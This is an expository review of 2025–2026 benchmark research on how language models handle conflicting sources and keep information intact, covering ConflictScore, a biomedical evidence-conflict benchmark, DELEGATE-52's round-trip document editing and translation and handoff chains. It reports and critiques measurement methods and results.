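Common measures of factual accuracy can't detect that an answer has left out one side. For example, FActScore splits an answer into claims and accepts a claim if any document supports it. In September 2025, Perplexity answered the question "Should we all get vaccinated?" by strongly recommending vaccination for everyone. FActScore's rule would accept this recommendation because some of the pages Perplexity had retrieved supported it, even though others described exceptions, such as people with severe allergies.

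Liu, Halfaker and colleagues (2026), in *ConflictScore*, compare each claim with each document separately. (This is not the team that defined citation recall.) A language model decides whether the document supports the claim, contradicts it or is irrelevant. For claim $i$ of $n$, let $D_i^+$ be the set of supporting documents and $D_i^-$ the set of contradicting ones. The two scores are

$$\text{count} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\big[\,|D_i^+|>0 \text{ and } |D_i^-|>0\,\big] \qquad \text{ratio} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{|D_i^-|}{|D_i^+|+|D_i^-|}$$

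The count is the share of claims that some documents support and others contradict. The ratio is the average share of relevant documents that contradict a claim. Lower values are better for both.

In the paper's main example, an answer makes six claims, and each has at least one supporting document, so FActScore would give it a perfect 1.0. But other documents contradict four of the claims, so the count is 4/6, or 0.67. The ratio, which is the average share of relevant documents that contradict a claim, is 0.38 over all six claims. That works out to 0.57 over the four disputed ones.

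Mentioning the disagreement can lower an answer's score, because a document counts as supporting a claim even if it supports only part of it. For example, a sentence that recommends vaccination but names exceptions gets support from both groups of pages. In the invented Ellerby paragraph, each of the two opening dates has one source for it and one against, so the score also detects the contradiction that citation recall and precision missed.

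The count has a serious gap, though, because it leaves out any claim that every relevant document contradicts. In an example from Liu and colleagues, an answer states that IPv6, the newer version of the internet's addressing system, is not fundamentally more secure than IPv4. One document supports this claim and five contradict it, so the count is 1 and the ratio is 5/6, or 0.83. If we remove the supporting document, the count falls to 0, the best possible score, even though the claim now has no support. The ratio rises to 1, so it does reflect the problem.

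Claims that no document addresses also distort the score. They add nothing to the count but increase the number of claims, so padding an answer with invented claims improves its score. The ratio for such a claim would be 0/0. Anyone who uses these scores also needs to check whether the sources support each claim.

### Detection, balance and feedback

Liu and colleagues built ConflictBench from five existing datasets to test whether a model can find disputed claims. It has 2,293 items, each with a claim and several documents, and 1,280 of them contain a conflict. Gemini 3.5 Flash found 90 percent of the conflicts and was right about 98 percent of the items it flagged, for an F1 score (the harmonic mean of the two rates) of 0.94. GPT-5.4 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 did about as well. The researchers examined 50 of Gemini's roughly 150 errors and attributed 28 to mistakes in the dataset's labels.

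The high score depends partly on easy cases. In four of the five datasets, an item without a conflict consists of one supporting document and two documents about other questions. The fifth dataset, ConflictingQA, uses real web pages about contentious questions. Gemini wrongly reported a conflict in 16 percent of its conflict-free items, and Claude Haiku 4.5 in 29 percent. The dataset has only 79 such items, but false alarms will probably be more common in real research than in the overall results.

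The researchers then used the score to test whether instructions make reports more balanced. Three models wrote three-paragraph reports on 100 contentious subjects, using pages that disagreed. The table gives the count, that is, the share of disputed claims:

| Model | No mention of conflict | Brief advice to hedge | Detailed rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 mini | 0.513 | 0.504 | 0.502 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 0.527 | 0.510 | 0.512 |
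| Qwen3-32B | 0.539 | 0.520 | 0.558 |

The brief advice helped slightly. The detailed rules, which asked the models to attribute information and point out conflicts, did no better overall and worsened Qwen3-32B's score. About half of the claims were disputed whatever the instructions.

The models may have mostly not followed the advice. Liu and colleagues suggest another explanation, that the score misses balance when a report spreads it over several statements. "One study reports a benefit; another reports none" is a fair summary, but if the software splits it into two claims, it may count both as disputed. The experiment can't separate these explanations, though having people rate some of the reports would help. The second explanation is worth taking seriously because, in earlier tests by Cattan and colleagues, the right instructions greatly improved how a model handled differing opinions.

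Telling a model about a specific conflict seems more useful. Liu and colleagues tried this with TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to elicit common misconceptions. Four models chose between two answers using ten search results. If the software found a conflict, the model received the details and answered again.

| Model | Search results only | General advice about conflicts | Details of the conflict |
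|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 84.9% | 86.8% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 84.2% | 84.5% | 85.2% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 82.6% | 83.9% | 85.0% |
| Qwen3-30B | 80.9% | 82.3% | 83.2% |

Gemini benefited most. On questions with a detected conflict, it corrected 37 of its 50 wrong answers and changed only 5 of its 171 right answers to wrong ones. GPT-4.1 mini corrected 16 of its 43 wrong answers and changed 8 of its 207 right answers to wrong ones. Some of the gain may come from answering twice, because the models that got general advice answered only once. A better comparison would have included a second attempt without the details.

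In one of the spoiled answers, a model had chosen the correct answer, that Singapore bans importing and selling chewing gum but not chewing it. After the feedback, it switched because several pages claimed that chewing gum was also illegal. The software treats all documents as equally reliable, so a common mistake can look like strong evidence.

TruthfulQA also tests a different skill from the one report writing requires. Each question has one right option, so the test measures whether knowing about a conflict helps a model resolve it, not whether the model reports the conflict fairly.

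### Biomedical studies with opposite findings

*Biomedical Evidence Conflicts* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, November 2026) introduces a benchmark that requires models to settle such conflicts in medical research. The researchers searched a database of relationships extracted from papers for pairs, such as a drug and a disease, for which some papers reported a positive relationship and others a negative one. They wrote a question for each pair and collected two to four abstracts. Every model gets the same abstracts, so differences in searching can't affect the results.

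This produced 88,617 sets of questions and abstracts, which an AI agent sorted into four states. Two domain reviewers then checked a sample of 5,000. After a final check by a language model, 3,602 questions remained.

| Evidence state | Example | Required answer | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compatible | Interferon is linked to a shortage of white blood cells, and adding the drug matrine reduces the risk | Combine the findings | 1,440 |
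| Apparent conflict | Oxidized LDL cholesterol increases the release of a protein in one type of cell, while a study of another type reports less movement of the protein | Answer for the cells that the question names | 901 |
| Substantive conflict | In some rat studies the heart hormone ANP stimulates renin, a kidney enzyme, and in others it inhibits renin | Choose one conclusion, and give the opposing findings as limitations | 780 |
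| Insufficient evidence | The question is how sodium affects the hormone prolactin, but the abstracts cover only how prolactin affects sodium | State that the evidence is missing, and name the gap | 481 |

The researchers gave eight models three tasks. In the recognition task, a model reads the question and the abstracts and names the evidence state. In the answering task, it writes a short conclusion with sources, a justification and limitations. A model judge checks whether the answer takes the required form, commits to a position where it should, stays within the evidence, covers the important findings and avoids contradicting itself. The judge doesn't see the reviewers' conclusion for this task. In the agreement task, the judge checks whether the conclusions from those same answers describe the same relationship, in the same direction, as the reviewers' conclusions.

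A model can do well on one of the last two tasks and badly on the other. It might match the reviewers' conclusion but leave out the opposing studies, or weigh all the studies properly but reach a different conclusion.

In the recognition task, the models answered 50 to 79 percent of the questions correctly, and they tended to understate conflicts. On average, they labeled 35 percent of the substantive conflicts as apparent ones and 30 percent of the apparent conflicts as compatible evidence.

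For the other two tasks, the researchers also ran a version in which they told the model the correct state and how to handle it. The following table gives agreement with the reviewers in that easier version:

| Model | Compatible | Apparent conflict | Substantive conflict | Insufficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 84.7% | 82.1% | 12.3% | 96.1% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 89.3% | 77.3% | 4.1% | 99.0% |
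| Gemma-3-27B | 83.7% | 72.5% | 7.4% | 57.6% |
| MedGemma-27B | 85.6% | 80.8% | 10.6% | 53.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 91.9% | 91.6% | 9.6% | 99.8% |
| MiniMax-M3.1-Flash | 95.1% | 93.0% | 13.5% | 100.0% |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 96.4% | 92.6% | 19.1% | 99.8% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 92.3% | 93.0% | 33.9% | 99.8% |

Agreement on substantive conflicts ranges from 4.10 to 33.85 percent, while most of the other scores are above 80 percent. The scores for apparent conflicts would probably be lower if the researchers hadn't made the task easier by adding the relevant study condition to the question. Training on medical text made little difference overall. MedGemma, a medical version of Gemma, did slightly better than Gemma on conflicts but had the same difficulty reporting that evidence was missing.

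Telling the models the state of the evidence changed the form of their answers more than the content. On substantive conflicts, the share of answers that passed the answering task rose from 5.0 to 15.1 percent, but agreement with the reviewers rose only from 12.9 to 13.8 percent. The share properly grounded in the abstracts fell by 3.8 percentage points, and the share without internal contradictions fell by 6.0 points. Some models invented a reason for their conclusion, or withdrew the conclusion in the limitations.

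### Why the answers don't match the reviewers'

A language model sorted the 5,376 answers that failed to match on substantive conflicts. Of these, 69.16 percent didn't commit to any main conclusion, and 15.16 percent chose a different conclusion that at least one of the abstracts supported. Only 1.49 percent misread the evidence, and most of the rest were borderline cases with no specific defect.

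The most common kind of failure varies by model. Failure to commit accounts for 89 percent of Qwen3.6-35B's failures, but 40 percent of GPT-6.1 Terra's and 32 percent of Gemini 3.6 Flash's. In another 29 percent of GPT-6.1 Terra's failures and 42 percent of Gemini's, the model's conclusion had support but differed from the reviewers' conclusion. This was Gemini's most common kind of failure.

When the eight models committed to a conclusion, 862 of their answers matched the reviewers' and 815 gave a different conclusion with support in the abstracts, so about 51 percent matched. For Gemini, 264 of 480 matched, or 55 percent. Many of the questions are about whether one substance raises or lowers another, so these rates aren't much better than chance. The calculation is rough because it leaves out the borderline cases and some conclusions differ in more than direction. Still, it suggests that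 getting models to commit more often wouldn't make most of their answers match the reviewers'.

The test conditions may have made the task harder. GPT-6.1 Terra ran with its reasoning switched off, Gemini 3.6 Flash ran at its lowest reasoning setting, and the instructions limited the main conclusion to 60 words. Longer reasoning might help models weigh several studies against each other.

The choice of judge matters less. The judge, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, was also one of the eight models and had helped to build the dataset. Gemini graded a sample of 400 answers as a second judge and agreed with DeepSeek on 90.5 percent of the verdicts about matching. Gemini accepted 24 percent of the answers on substantive conflicts and DeepSeek 15 percent, so the scores are low with either judge.

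### When is hedging an error?

Cattan and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues disagree about what a good answer is. Cattan and colleagues group contradictory research findings with differing opinions and require a neutral summary. Zhang and colleagues require a verdict that also states the opposing evidence. An answer that fairly describes the studies for and against fasting in diabetes without giving a verdict would therefore meet only Cattan and colleagues' standard.

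Zhang and colleagues describe the failure to commit as an entrenched bias toward hedging. But the judge was told to fail any abstention on these questions, "even if scientifically defensible", so some of the 69 percent may be answers that a careful scientist would accept.

There is a good argument for requiring a verdict, since a doctor can't do much with a list of opposing studies and the abstracts often contain a reason to prefer one side. In one question, early evidence conflicts with a randomized trial, which is normally a much stronger kind of study. Presenting the two as equally strong makes the evidence look more balanced than it is. Some models' answers mentioned the trial only among the limitations.

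The argument is weaker when the right verdict is uncertain. The reviewers read only abstracts, which leave out much of the detail needed to judge a study, such as the full methods and statistics. They also started from a conclusion proposed by software, which they then checked against the text. The software had ranked the possible conclusions by how far the abstracts supported or challenged each one, giving slightly more initial weight to original research (0.65) than to reviews (0.62) and a tiny bonus for journals with a higher citation ranking.

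The reviewers agreed about 88 percent of the time when giving yes-or-no verdicts on three points: whether the state was correct, whether the answer fitted the question and whether the evidence supported it. In a substantive conflict, the evidence supports more than one conclusion. Zhang and colleagues write that they kept only questions where one conclusion was clearly better supported, but the agreement figures don't measure how often two reviewers would have independently picked the same conclusion.

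The selection suggests that these cases were difficult. The review and final check kept 1,440 of the 1,500 questions that the agent had labeled as compatible, but only 780 of the 1,500 that it had labeled as substantive conflicts. Questions were dropped when a reviewer or the checking model found a problem with the label or the proposed answer, so the remaining ones should be more reliable.

A question about the gene MTHFR illustrates the uncertainty. The reviewers concluded that one variant of the gene increases the risk of colorectal cancer. Gemini answered that the variant reduces the risk, citing a meta-analysis and a review from the supplied abstracts. Medical researchers usually give a meta-analysis, which combines the results of many studies, more weight than a single study. The reviewers may still be right, for example if the meta-analysis is old or covers different patients. But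 Gemini's reason was sensible, so it's hard to call this a failure of reasoning. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that other interpretations can have some support in highly contentious cases.

The instructions may also have discouraged models from choosing. They prohibited the use of "quality rankings". The researchers meant outside scores such as journal rankings, but a model could easily read this as a ban on judging study quality. Zhang and colleagues tried a clearer wording on 100 questions, and the number of matching answers rose from 6 to 9, which could be chance. They tested this only with Qwen3.6-35B, the model that matched least often, so the result is weak evidence about models like Gemini, which already chose much more often.

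Hedging is clearly an error when a question has one current answer, such as how many countries recognize same-sex marriage. It's also an error when the sources contain a reason to prefer one conclusion and most competent readers would accept that reason. If competent readers would disagree after reading the same studies, a verdict is partly a guess, and describing the disagreement is more honest. A benchmark could measure agreement by having several reviewers answer each question independently, with "cannot tell" as an option, and require a verdict only where they agreed.

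The two approaches are also easier to combine than they seem. The sentence "ANP probably inhibits renin, although some rat studies found the opposite" commits to a conclusion and reports the opposing evidence. If it also gave a reason for preferring that conclusion, it could pass Zhang and colleagues' test. It could also score well on Liu and colleagues' measure if the software didn't split it into separate claims, because every study would support part of it.

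### Labeling the conflict before answering

*From Evidence to Judgment* (Mishra, Sharma and colleagues, 2026; revised from a paper first posted in December 2025) uses a rule much like this compromise. It adopts the five types from *DRAGged into Conflicts*, but its rule for differing findings is that a model should present each view and avoid taking a side "unless the evidence strongly supports one".

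The researchers trained four open models, with 7 to 32 billion parameters, to write out their reasoning in a fixed format called a trace. The model first judges whether each document supports an answer and notes its key fact. It then names the type of conflict, and either answers with citations or refuses if the evidence is insufficient. The test had 736 new questions, including 128 that couldn't be answered from the documents.

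The clearest improvement was in refusing. The F1 score for refusals was at most 0.429 before the training and at least 0.826 after it. Much of this gain doesn't depend on the trace, though. The researchers also trained two of the models on the final answers alone and compared the results under a short, 40-word prompt:

| Model | No training | Trained on answers only | Trained on traces |
|---|---|---|---|
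| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.015 | 0.796 | 0.934 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.031 | 0.743 | 0.881 |

(The figures are F1 scores for refusals.)

The trace added about 0.14 for each model, a worthwhile gain, but the models trained on traces also had 3 to 6 percent more examples and some extra exercises, such as naming only the type of conflict. Their output was about ten times as long, which makes the method more expensive to run.

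For questions that the documents could answer, the benefits of training are less clear. With the 40-word prompt, the trained models supported and cited their claims far more often than the untrained ones. With a detailed prompt of almost 2,000 words, the gap was much smaller, and the largest model's score fell slightly, from 0.85 to 0.81. The trained models adopted the correct answer more often in only 7 of 12 combinations of model and prompt, about what chance would produce. Their answers suited the type of conflict more often in 11 of the 12, but the judges agreed only moderately with people about whether an answer suited the conflict (a kappa of 0.41), so the direction of that change is more trustworthy than its size.

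Mishra and colleagues also gave the trained models the correct conflict label, to test whether wrong labels were making their answers worse. The share of answers whose form suited the conflict type rose by only about one percentage point, while Cattan and colleagues had found an average gain of 24 points with untrained models. Training had probably already taught the models which form of answer suits each type. The label didn't help them reach the correct answer, and it similarly did little to help the models in the biomedical test match the reviewers.

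Correct notes on each document were more useful than the label. When given the notes instead, the models made better-supported claims in all 12 combinations, by about five percentage points on average. They also adopted the correct answer more often in 9 of the 12, although that could be chance. A label indicates what form the answer should take, but a model also needs information about what each source supports to choose between them.

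## Documents edited over many steps: the DELEGATE-52 test

The tests so far examined what a model wrote from several sources. A document can also lose content just because a model keeps editing it, even without new sources. In April 2026, Laban, Schnabel and Neville of Microsoft Research released DELEGATE-52, a benchmark that measures this loss in what they call delegated work, where a user hands a document to a model and checks little or nothing between edits.

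### The round trip

Grading an edit normally requires a correct version to compare it with. DELEGATE-52 has more than 2,000 edits from dozens of professions, so having experts write those versions would be very expensive. Instead, the benchmark pairs every edit with its inverse. In one pair, the model splits an accounting ledger into separate files by expense category. Then, in a new session, it is asked to merge the files into one ledger. If it made no mistakes, the result matches the original.

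Each step is a fresh session, and the model doesn't know that it is undoing earlier work, as Laban explained in VentureBeat's *Frontier AI models don't just delete document content*. If $M(x; s)$ is the document that the model writes when given instruction $x$ and document $s$, round trip $i$ is

$$s_i = M\big(x_i^{\leftarrow};\, M(x_i^{\rightarrow};\, s_{i-1})\big)$$

where $x_i^{\rightarrow}$ is the edit and $x_i^{\leftarrow}$ its inverse. The score after $n$ round trips, or $2n$ interactions, is the similarity between the original $s_0$ and the current version $s_n$.

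Some edits destroy the information needed to reverse them. If a model reorders the sections of a report, nobody can restore the old order from the result alone. In such cases, the instructions require the model to save the original order in a separate file.

Each of the 52 domains has its own program for scoring how similar two versions of a document are. The program turns each version into structured data, such as the ingredients and steps of a recipe, and compares the data on a scale from 0 to 1. Harmless differences, such as spacing, don't lower the score. To test each program, the researchers deleted parts of a document. If they removed 2 of 10 blocks, the score had to fall to 0.8 or lower.

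The researchers also tested GPT-5.4 as a judge on about 9,900 reconstructed documents. Its ratings correlated with the domain scores at 0.63, but at only 0.47 when the original and reconstructed versions were similar in length. It tended to rate damaged documents too highly because they still looked right. This comparison treats the domain scores as correct, but a program probably counts ledger entries more reliably than a model judges them.

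The round-trip score can also be too high when a model skips all or part of an edit. A model that returned every document unchanged would get a perfect score. To check for this, the researchers had GPT-5.4 classify 12,409 editing steps, and it labeled 93.8 percent of them as at least partial attempts at the edit. In 16.7 percent of the steps, though, the models carried out only part of the instruction, and a partial edit is probably easier to reverse than a full one.

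The inverse can also hide a mistake. If the model files a restaurant bill under travel, merging the files may put the bill back where it was, and the score won't show the error. The score therefore measures how well content survives editing, and it could be high even when the separate files a user needed are wrong.

### How much the documents lost

The benchmark has 310 work environments, each with a real document of 2,000 to 5,000 tokens and usually five to ten pairs of edits. Each environment also includes 8,000 to 12,000 tokens of related but irrelevant files, because models used for work often receive more than they need. The researchers ran 19 models through ten round trips, or 20 interactions.

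On average, the documents lost about half their content, as measured by the score. Documents edited by the three best models (Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4) lost about 25 percent. Gemini's final score was 80.9 percent and GPT-5.4's was 71.5 percent.

The results varied a lot by domain. The researchers called a model ready for a domain if it finished with a score of 98 percent or higher. Python code was the only domain in which most models met that standard. Gemini met it in 11 of the 52 domains. The models did badly on fiction, recipes and earnings statements.

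In single round trips, GPT-5.2 preserved documents with a lot of repetition, numbers and punctuation better than ordinary prose. Training may explain part of this, since developers can check code automatically and train on the result. But each domain has its own scoring program, and some may be stricter, so small differences between domains don't mean much.

### A few large failures

In individual runs, scores fall mostly in large drops, though the smooth decline in the average scores makes the damage look gradual. The researchers call a round trip a critical failure if it lowers the score by at least 10 points, and these failures account for 81 to 97 percent of all the drops, depending on the model.

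| Model | Critical failure in first round trip | At least one in ten round trips | Share of all drops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.5% | 38.1% | 86.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 13.7% | 49.7% | 86.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 13.9% | 55.2% | 80.9% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 18.5% | 61.3% | 87.2% |
| GPT-5 | 14.9% | 71.5% | 92.9% |
| GPT-4o | 77.2% | 96.4% | 95.7% |

(The first two columns of figures give the share of runs.)

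GPT-5.4's final score of 71.5 percent is therefore not typical of individual documents. Critical failures lowered its score by an average of 26.4 points per run, but they occurred in only 55 percent of runs, so they must have taken about 48 points off each affected run. Smaller drops together took off about 6 points per run. This fits the view in *The Horizon Gap* that long runs tend to end either well or very badly.

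A critical failure can be one large mistake or many small ones. For example, a model could lose 30 points in one step by rewriting every entry in a slightly wrong form. Either way, the loss tends to come suddenly after several clean edits, so finding no errors in the first few steps is weaker evidence that later steps will be correct than it seems.

The researchers also separated missing content from content that was present but wrong. If the original has $n_{\text{ref}}$ elements, such as ledger entries, the edited version has $n_{\text{gen}}$ and the similarity score is $s$, then

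$$\text{deletion} = 1 - c \qquad \text{corruption} = c - s \qquad c = \min\!\left(\frac{n_{\text{gen}}}{n_{\text{ref}}},\, 1\right)$$

Suppose a model returns only 95 entries of a 100-entry ledger and scores 0.75. Of the 25 points lost, 5 are due to deletion and 20 to corruption.

In the 38 domains where such counts make sense, deletion caused 70 to 73 percent of the loss for weak models such as GPT-4o, but only 22 to 27 percent for Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Corruption is harder to notice than deletion because the document keeps its length. The difference between the models may be smaller, because when the researchers labeled individual failures instead, deletion made up 28 percent for Opus and 43 percent for GPT-4o. The formula behind the first percentages also counts a deleted entry as corruption if the model invents a replacement.

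Splitting and merging were the hardest of the 11 kinds of operation that the researchers tagged, followed by sorting items into classes. Both require the model to handle the whole document at once, and it can drop or misplace items. Changing strings of text was easier. But these differences are small. Whether an edit involved splitting or merging had a correlation of −0.08 with the score, which explains less than 1 percent of the variation. The number of operations in an edit had an even weaker correlation (−0.04), although GPT-5.2's average score fell from 94.0 percent on edits with one operation to 82.6 percent on the few edits with five.

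### Testing the constant-rate model

DELEGATE-52 provides a good test of the simple model in which each stage preserves the same share $p$, so that $p^n$ is left after $n$ stages. GPT-5.4 kept 94.3 percent after one round trip. At that rate it would have kept $0.943^{10}$, or about 56 percent, after ten, but it kept 71.5 percent. The prediction was too pessimistic for three other models as well:

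| Model | After one round trip | Predicted after ten | Measured after ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 94.3% | 56% | 71.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 92.7% | 47% | 66.1% |
| GPT-5.1 | 90.8% | 38% | 60.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 88.9% | 31% | 49.5% |

The loss slowed as the runs went on. GPT-5.4 lost 5.7 percent of what was left in the first round trip, 3.2 percent in the fifth and 0.8 percent in the tenth.

Repeated edits are one reason. Each environment has about seven pairs of edits on average, so by the eighth round trip most models were repeating edits they had already done. To test the effect, the researchers ran relays that used the same pair of edits all ten times. In those relays, GPT-5.4's score fell 6 points in the first round trip, to 94.0 percent, and about 7 more over the next nine, to 87.1 percent. When the edits varied, its score fell from 94.7 percent after the first round trip to 66.9 percent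 after the tenth. Perhaps a given edit tends to damage the same things each time, and something that is already gone can't be lost again.

But repetition can't explain the whole slowdown, because the loss rate fell by almost half in the first five round trips, when nearly all the edits were new.

Differences between documents probably explain much of the rest. Suppose, as an invented example, that 70 percent of documents are never damaged and the other 30 percent lose 19 percent of what is left in every round trip. The average after one round trip is 94.3 percent, the same as GPT-5.4's. After ten it is about 74 percent, because the damaged documents have little left to lose and the others are still intact. The critical failures also suggest that documents differ. If each round trip had independently caused a critical failure in 13.9 percent of runs, 78 percent of runs would have had at least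 one by the end, but only 55 percent did.

No document seems entirely safe, though. The researchers extended some relays to 100 interactions by repeating the same edits, and GPT-5.4's score ended at 58.7 percent. The score was still falling, although it was far above the 5 percent expected from a constant rate of decline.

These results seem to conflict with those of Sinha and colleagues, who found that accuracy per step usually fell as a task went on. In their test, the model could see its own earlier wrong answers. In DELEGATE-52, every step begins in a new session, so the model sees the damaged document but no record of how it got that way. Sinha's models also had to get each step exactly right, while DELEGATE-52 gives partial credit.

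A developer therefore can't reliably forecast the result of many edits by testing one and multiplying. The ranking of models can also change, as when GPT-5 had fewer critical failures than Kimi K2.5 in the first round trip but more by the tenth. A workflow in which every edit is different would probably lose more than these relays did, as the researchers suspect.

### Document size, irrelevant files and tools

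The researchers varied the conditions one at a time. The table shows the results for GPT-5.4:

| Condition | After 2 interactions | After 20 interactions |
|---|---|---|
| Main test | 94.3% | 71.5% |
| No irrelevant files | 94.7% | 77.8% |
| With basic tools | 89.2% | 68.3% |
| Document of 1,000 tokens | 97.3% | 91.4% |
| Document of 10,000 tokens | 90.1% | 59.9% |

(The tests of document size used only five domains and no irrelevant files, so those rows aren't directly comparable with the others.)

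Larger documents degraded more, and the gap between the smallest and largest grew from 7 points to almost 32 as the edits accumulated. The researchers describe this as a snowball effect, but the data don't require any special interaction between document size and the number of edits. Ordinary compounding at constant rates would leave 76 percent of the small document and 35 percent of the large one, an even wider gap of 41 points. The results also show that testing a short document over a few edits can miss most of the problem.

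Irrelevant files did little harm at first. Removing them improved GPT-5.4's score by less than half a point after two interactions but by more than 6 points after 20. For GPT-4.1, removing them appeared to make the first score slightly worse, so an early measurement can miss the effect. Deep research systems often pass along pages that turn out to be irrelevant, and a single-step test would make this look almost harmless.

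More surprisingly, all four models tested with tools did worse than without them, by about 6 points on average. In the main test, the model gets all the files and writes out the edited document in full. In the version with tools, it can read, write and delete files and run Python programs, and it sees only the names of the irrelevant files until it opens them. GPT-5.4 opened only 16 percent of the irrelevant files, which should have helped.

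Laban told VentureBeat that the models can't reliably write programs for so many file types on the spot, and that they rewrite the whole file when a program won't work. GPT-5.4 used each approach in about half of its edits. His explanation is plausible but incomplete, because the models also rewrote whole files in the main test and did better there. Laban recommends narrow tools made for one format, such as a function that moves an entry within a ledger. That seems sensible because such a function can't alter the other entries, but the researchers didn't test it.

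They also used the method to test nine image models on photographs. None scored above 65 percent after two interactions, and the best ended at about 30 percent. These scores are weaker evidence about the models than the text results are, because at least one of the edits isn't really reversible. It repaints a photograph in the style of Van Gogh, and even a perfect editor would have to guess at the lost detail to recover the original.

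### Microsoft's clarification

After the paper attracted a lot of attention, Microsoft Research published *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability* in May 2026. According to the note, DELEGATE-52 is a stress test and doesn't measure a model's overall ability or whether users get what they want. The tools in the experiment were also much simpler than those in commercial products, which add verification, specialized tools and human oversight. The note repeats the main findings that strong models lost roughly 19 to 34 percent over 20 interactions, but less than 1 percent on Python.

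Much of this criticism is fair, since hardly anyone splits a ledger and merges it again, then puts the same file through nine more such cycles. Many real edits also change only one paragraph, while the test's edits transform much of the document. The 25 percent loss is therefore a poor forecast of what an ordinary user will lose. But some conditions in the test were easier than real work, because the documents were short, the edits repeated, and each instruction was complete and precise.

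The claim that commercial systems can reduce the damage is harder to assess because Microsoft Research gives no measurements for it. Microsoft also sells AI assistants for editing documents, so it has a commercial interest in the claim. The claim is still plausible for structured files. After a ledger is split, a program can check that the number of entries and the total amount haven't changed, which would catch many of the worst failures. Verification may help least with prose, where the models did worst, because a short story has no total to check.

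*DocOps* (July 2026), a later benchmark of 210 document tasks, offers some indirect evidence. It tested agents in several software setups, and performance still fell substantially when tasks were longer, steps depended on each other or the agent had to preserve the document's structure. The agents repeatedly lost track of the overall state of their work and failed to check whether the result meant what it should. Agents with more elaborate software can therefore still have these problems, although *DocOps* doesn't measure how much content disappears over repeated edits.

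### Newer models

Scores on DELEGATE-52 have risen quickly. The November 2024 version of GPT-4o ended at 14.7 percent, and GPT-5.4, from March 2026, ended at 71.5 percent. Laban expects models to reach the top of the scale soon if the trend continues, though he thinks companies will still need custom tools for their unusual file types.

The published scores stop at GPT-5.4's generation. Stronger models have come out since, and they may well do much better. To meet the readiness standard of keeping 98 percent after ten round trips, a model losing content at a constant rate could lose only about 0.2 percent in each, while GPT-5.4 lost 5.7 percent in its first. Most of the loss comes from a few critical failures, so a newer model could get much closer to the standard by avoiding those alone.

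*WordInferBench* (November 2026), a more recent benchmark, also addresses the round trip's main weakness. It has agents edit Microsoft Word documents and compares the results with reference versions, scoring the requested change and the rest of the document separately. An agent passes the preservation check only if the comparison finds no difference in any of the other parts it covers, so returning the file unchanged would pass that check but fail the edit. However, someone has to supply a correct version of every document, which DELEGATE-52 was designed to avoid.

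## Facts and certainty passed from model to model

Agents in a research system rewrite each other's messages, though they seldom edit a shared document. In *LLM as a Broken Telephone*, Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025) studied what happens to information in a chain of rewrites by having models translate short English texts into another language and back, 100 times in a row. Several later studies of handoffs start from this experiment.

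### A hundred rounds of translation

The texts came from book summaries, film scripts and news articles, and the main models were Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. One article began with a lorry driver who was fined because slabs fell off his vehicle and wrecked a passing car worth £50,000. After 100 rounds of translation through Thai, the text described a small car that received $50,000 in compensation after a large rock hit it and caused an explosion.

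The researchers scored the English versions with FActScore, which here measures the share of a text's claims that the original supports. The score doesn't measure omissions, so a translation that dropped half the article could still get a perfect score.

On the news articles, the score fell roughly five times as fast with translation through Thai as through French. When the researchers sent texts through several languages and picked a model at random for each translation, the original supported less than 8 percent of the claims after 10 rounds and about 4 percent after 100. Scores also fell when the models only rephrased the articles in English.

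Two changes reduced the loss in small tests with Llama on 30 articles. One was lowering the temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses words. At a temperature of 1, the score kept falling with each round of translation through French. Near zero, it dropped slightly in the first two rounds and then held steady, probably because a model that always picks the most likely translation soon reaches a text that comes back unchanged. The other change was a stricter prompt that prohibited adding, omitting or modifying any detail.

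None of these models had more than nine billion parameters, so the experiment can't show whether stronger models have the same problem.

### Twelve facts through six handoffs

In *Faithful, Not Corrective*, Zeng (2026) tested a strong model and a very weak one on messages resembling work handoffs. A program wrote each brief from twelve invented facts about a software migration, a technical incident or a shipment, such as who owns a task, how many days remain and which step is forbidden. Because the facts were invented, a model couldn't fill gaps from general knowledge.

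The first model in the chain rewrites the brief in one of five formats. Each later model sees only the previous message and is told to pass on the complete handoff in the same format. A grader then answers twelve questions using only the message, and a program compares the answers with the original facts.

After six handoffs, the strong model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, still had at least 97.3 percent of the facts in every format. A version of Qwen2.5 with 1.5 billion parameters had between 61 and 82 percent. The table shows the weak model's results on a second measure that needs no grader, the share of facts whose original wording is still in the message:

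| Format | After first handoff | After sixth | Points lost in between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prose, with an instruction to convey every fact and copy names and numbers exactly | 94.7% | 81.5% | 13.2 |
| Free prose | 87.3% | 70.7% | 16.6 |
| JSON, a standard data format, with six fixed headings such as "people" and "quantities" | 84.2% | 80.0% | 4.2 |
| Triples (lines of subject, relation and object) | 83.0% | 64.5% | 18.5 |
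| Key-value lines, with a separate label for each fact | 72.5% | 59.3% | 13.2 |

The weak model lost facts when it first converted the prose brief into a rigid format, and lost others as it rewrote the message at later handoffs. By the grader's count, the first conversion lost 20 percent of the facts in JSON and 23.5 percent in key-value lines, compared with only about 4 percent in precise prose. Over the next five handoffs, JSON lost another 4.7 percentage points, while the other formats lost between 14 and 22. JSON therefore rose from fourth place in facts kept after the first handoff to second after the sixth.

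Zeng suggests that JSON drifted least because its headings never change, so every fact has a fixed place in the next message. The comparison with key-value lines, which have no fixed set of labels, supports this. Both formats lost a similar share of facts at the start, but key-value lines then drifted three times as much as JSON. It's therefore unlikely that JSON looked stable only because it had already lost its most fragile facts. However, Zeng tested only one format with fixed headings, and JSON may have drifted less because the model had seen more of it in training.

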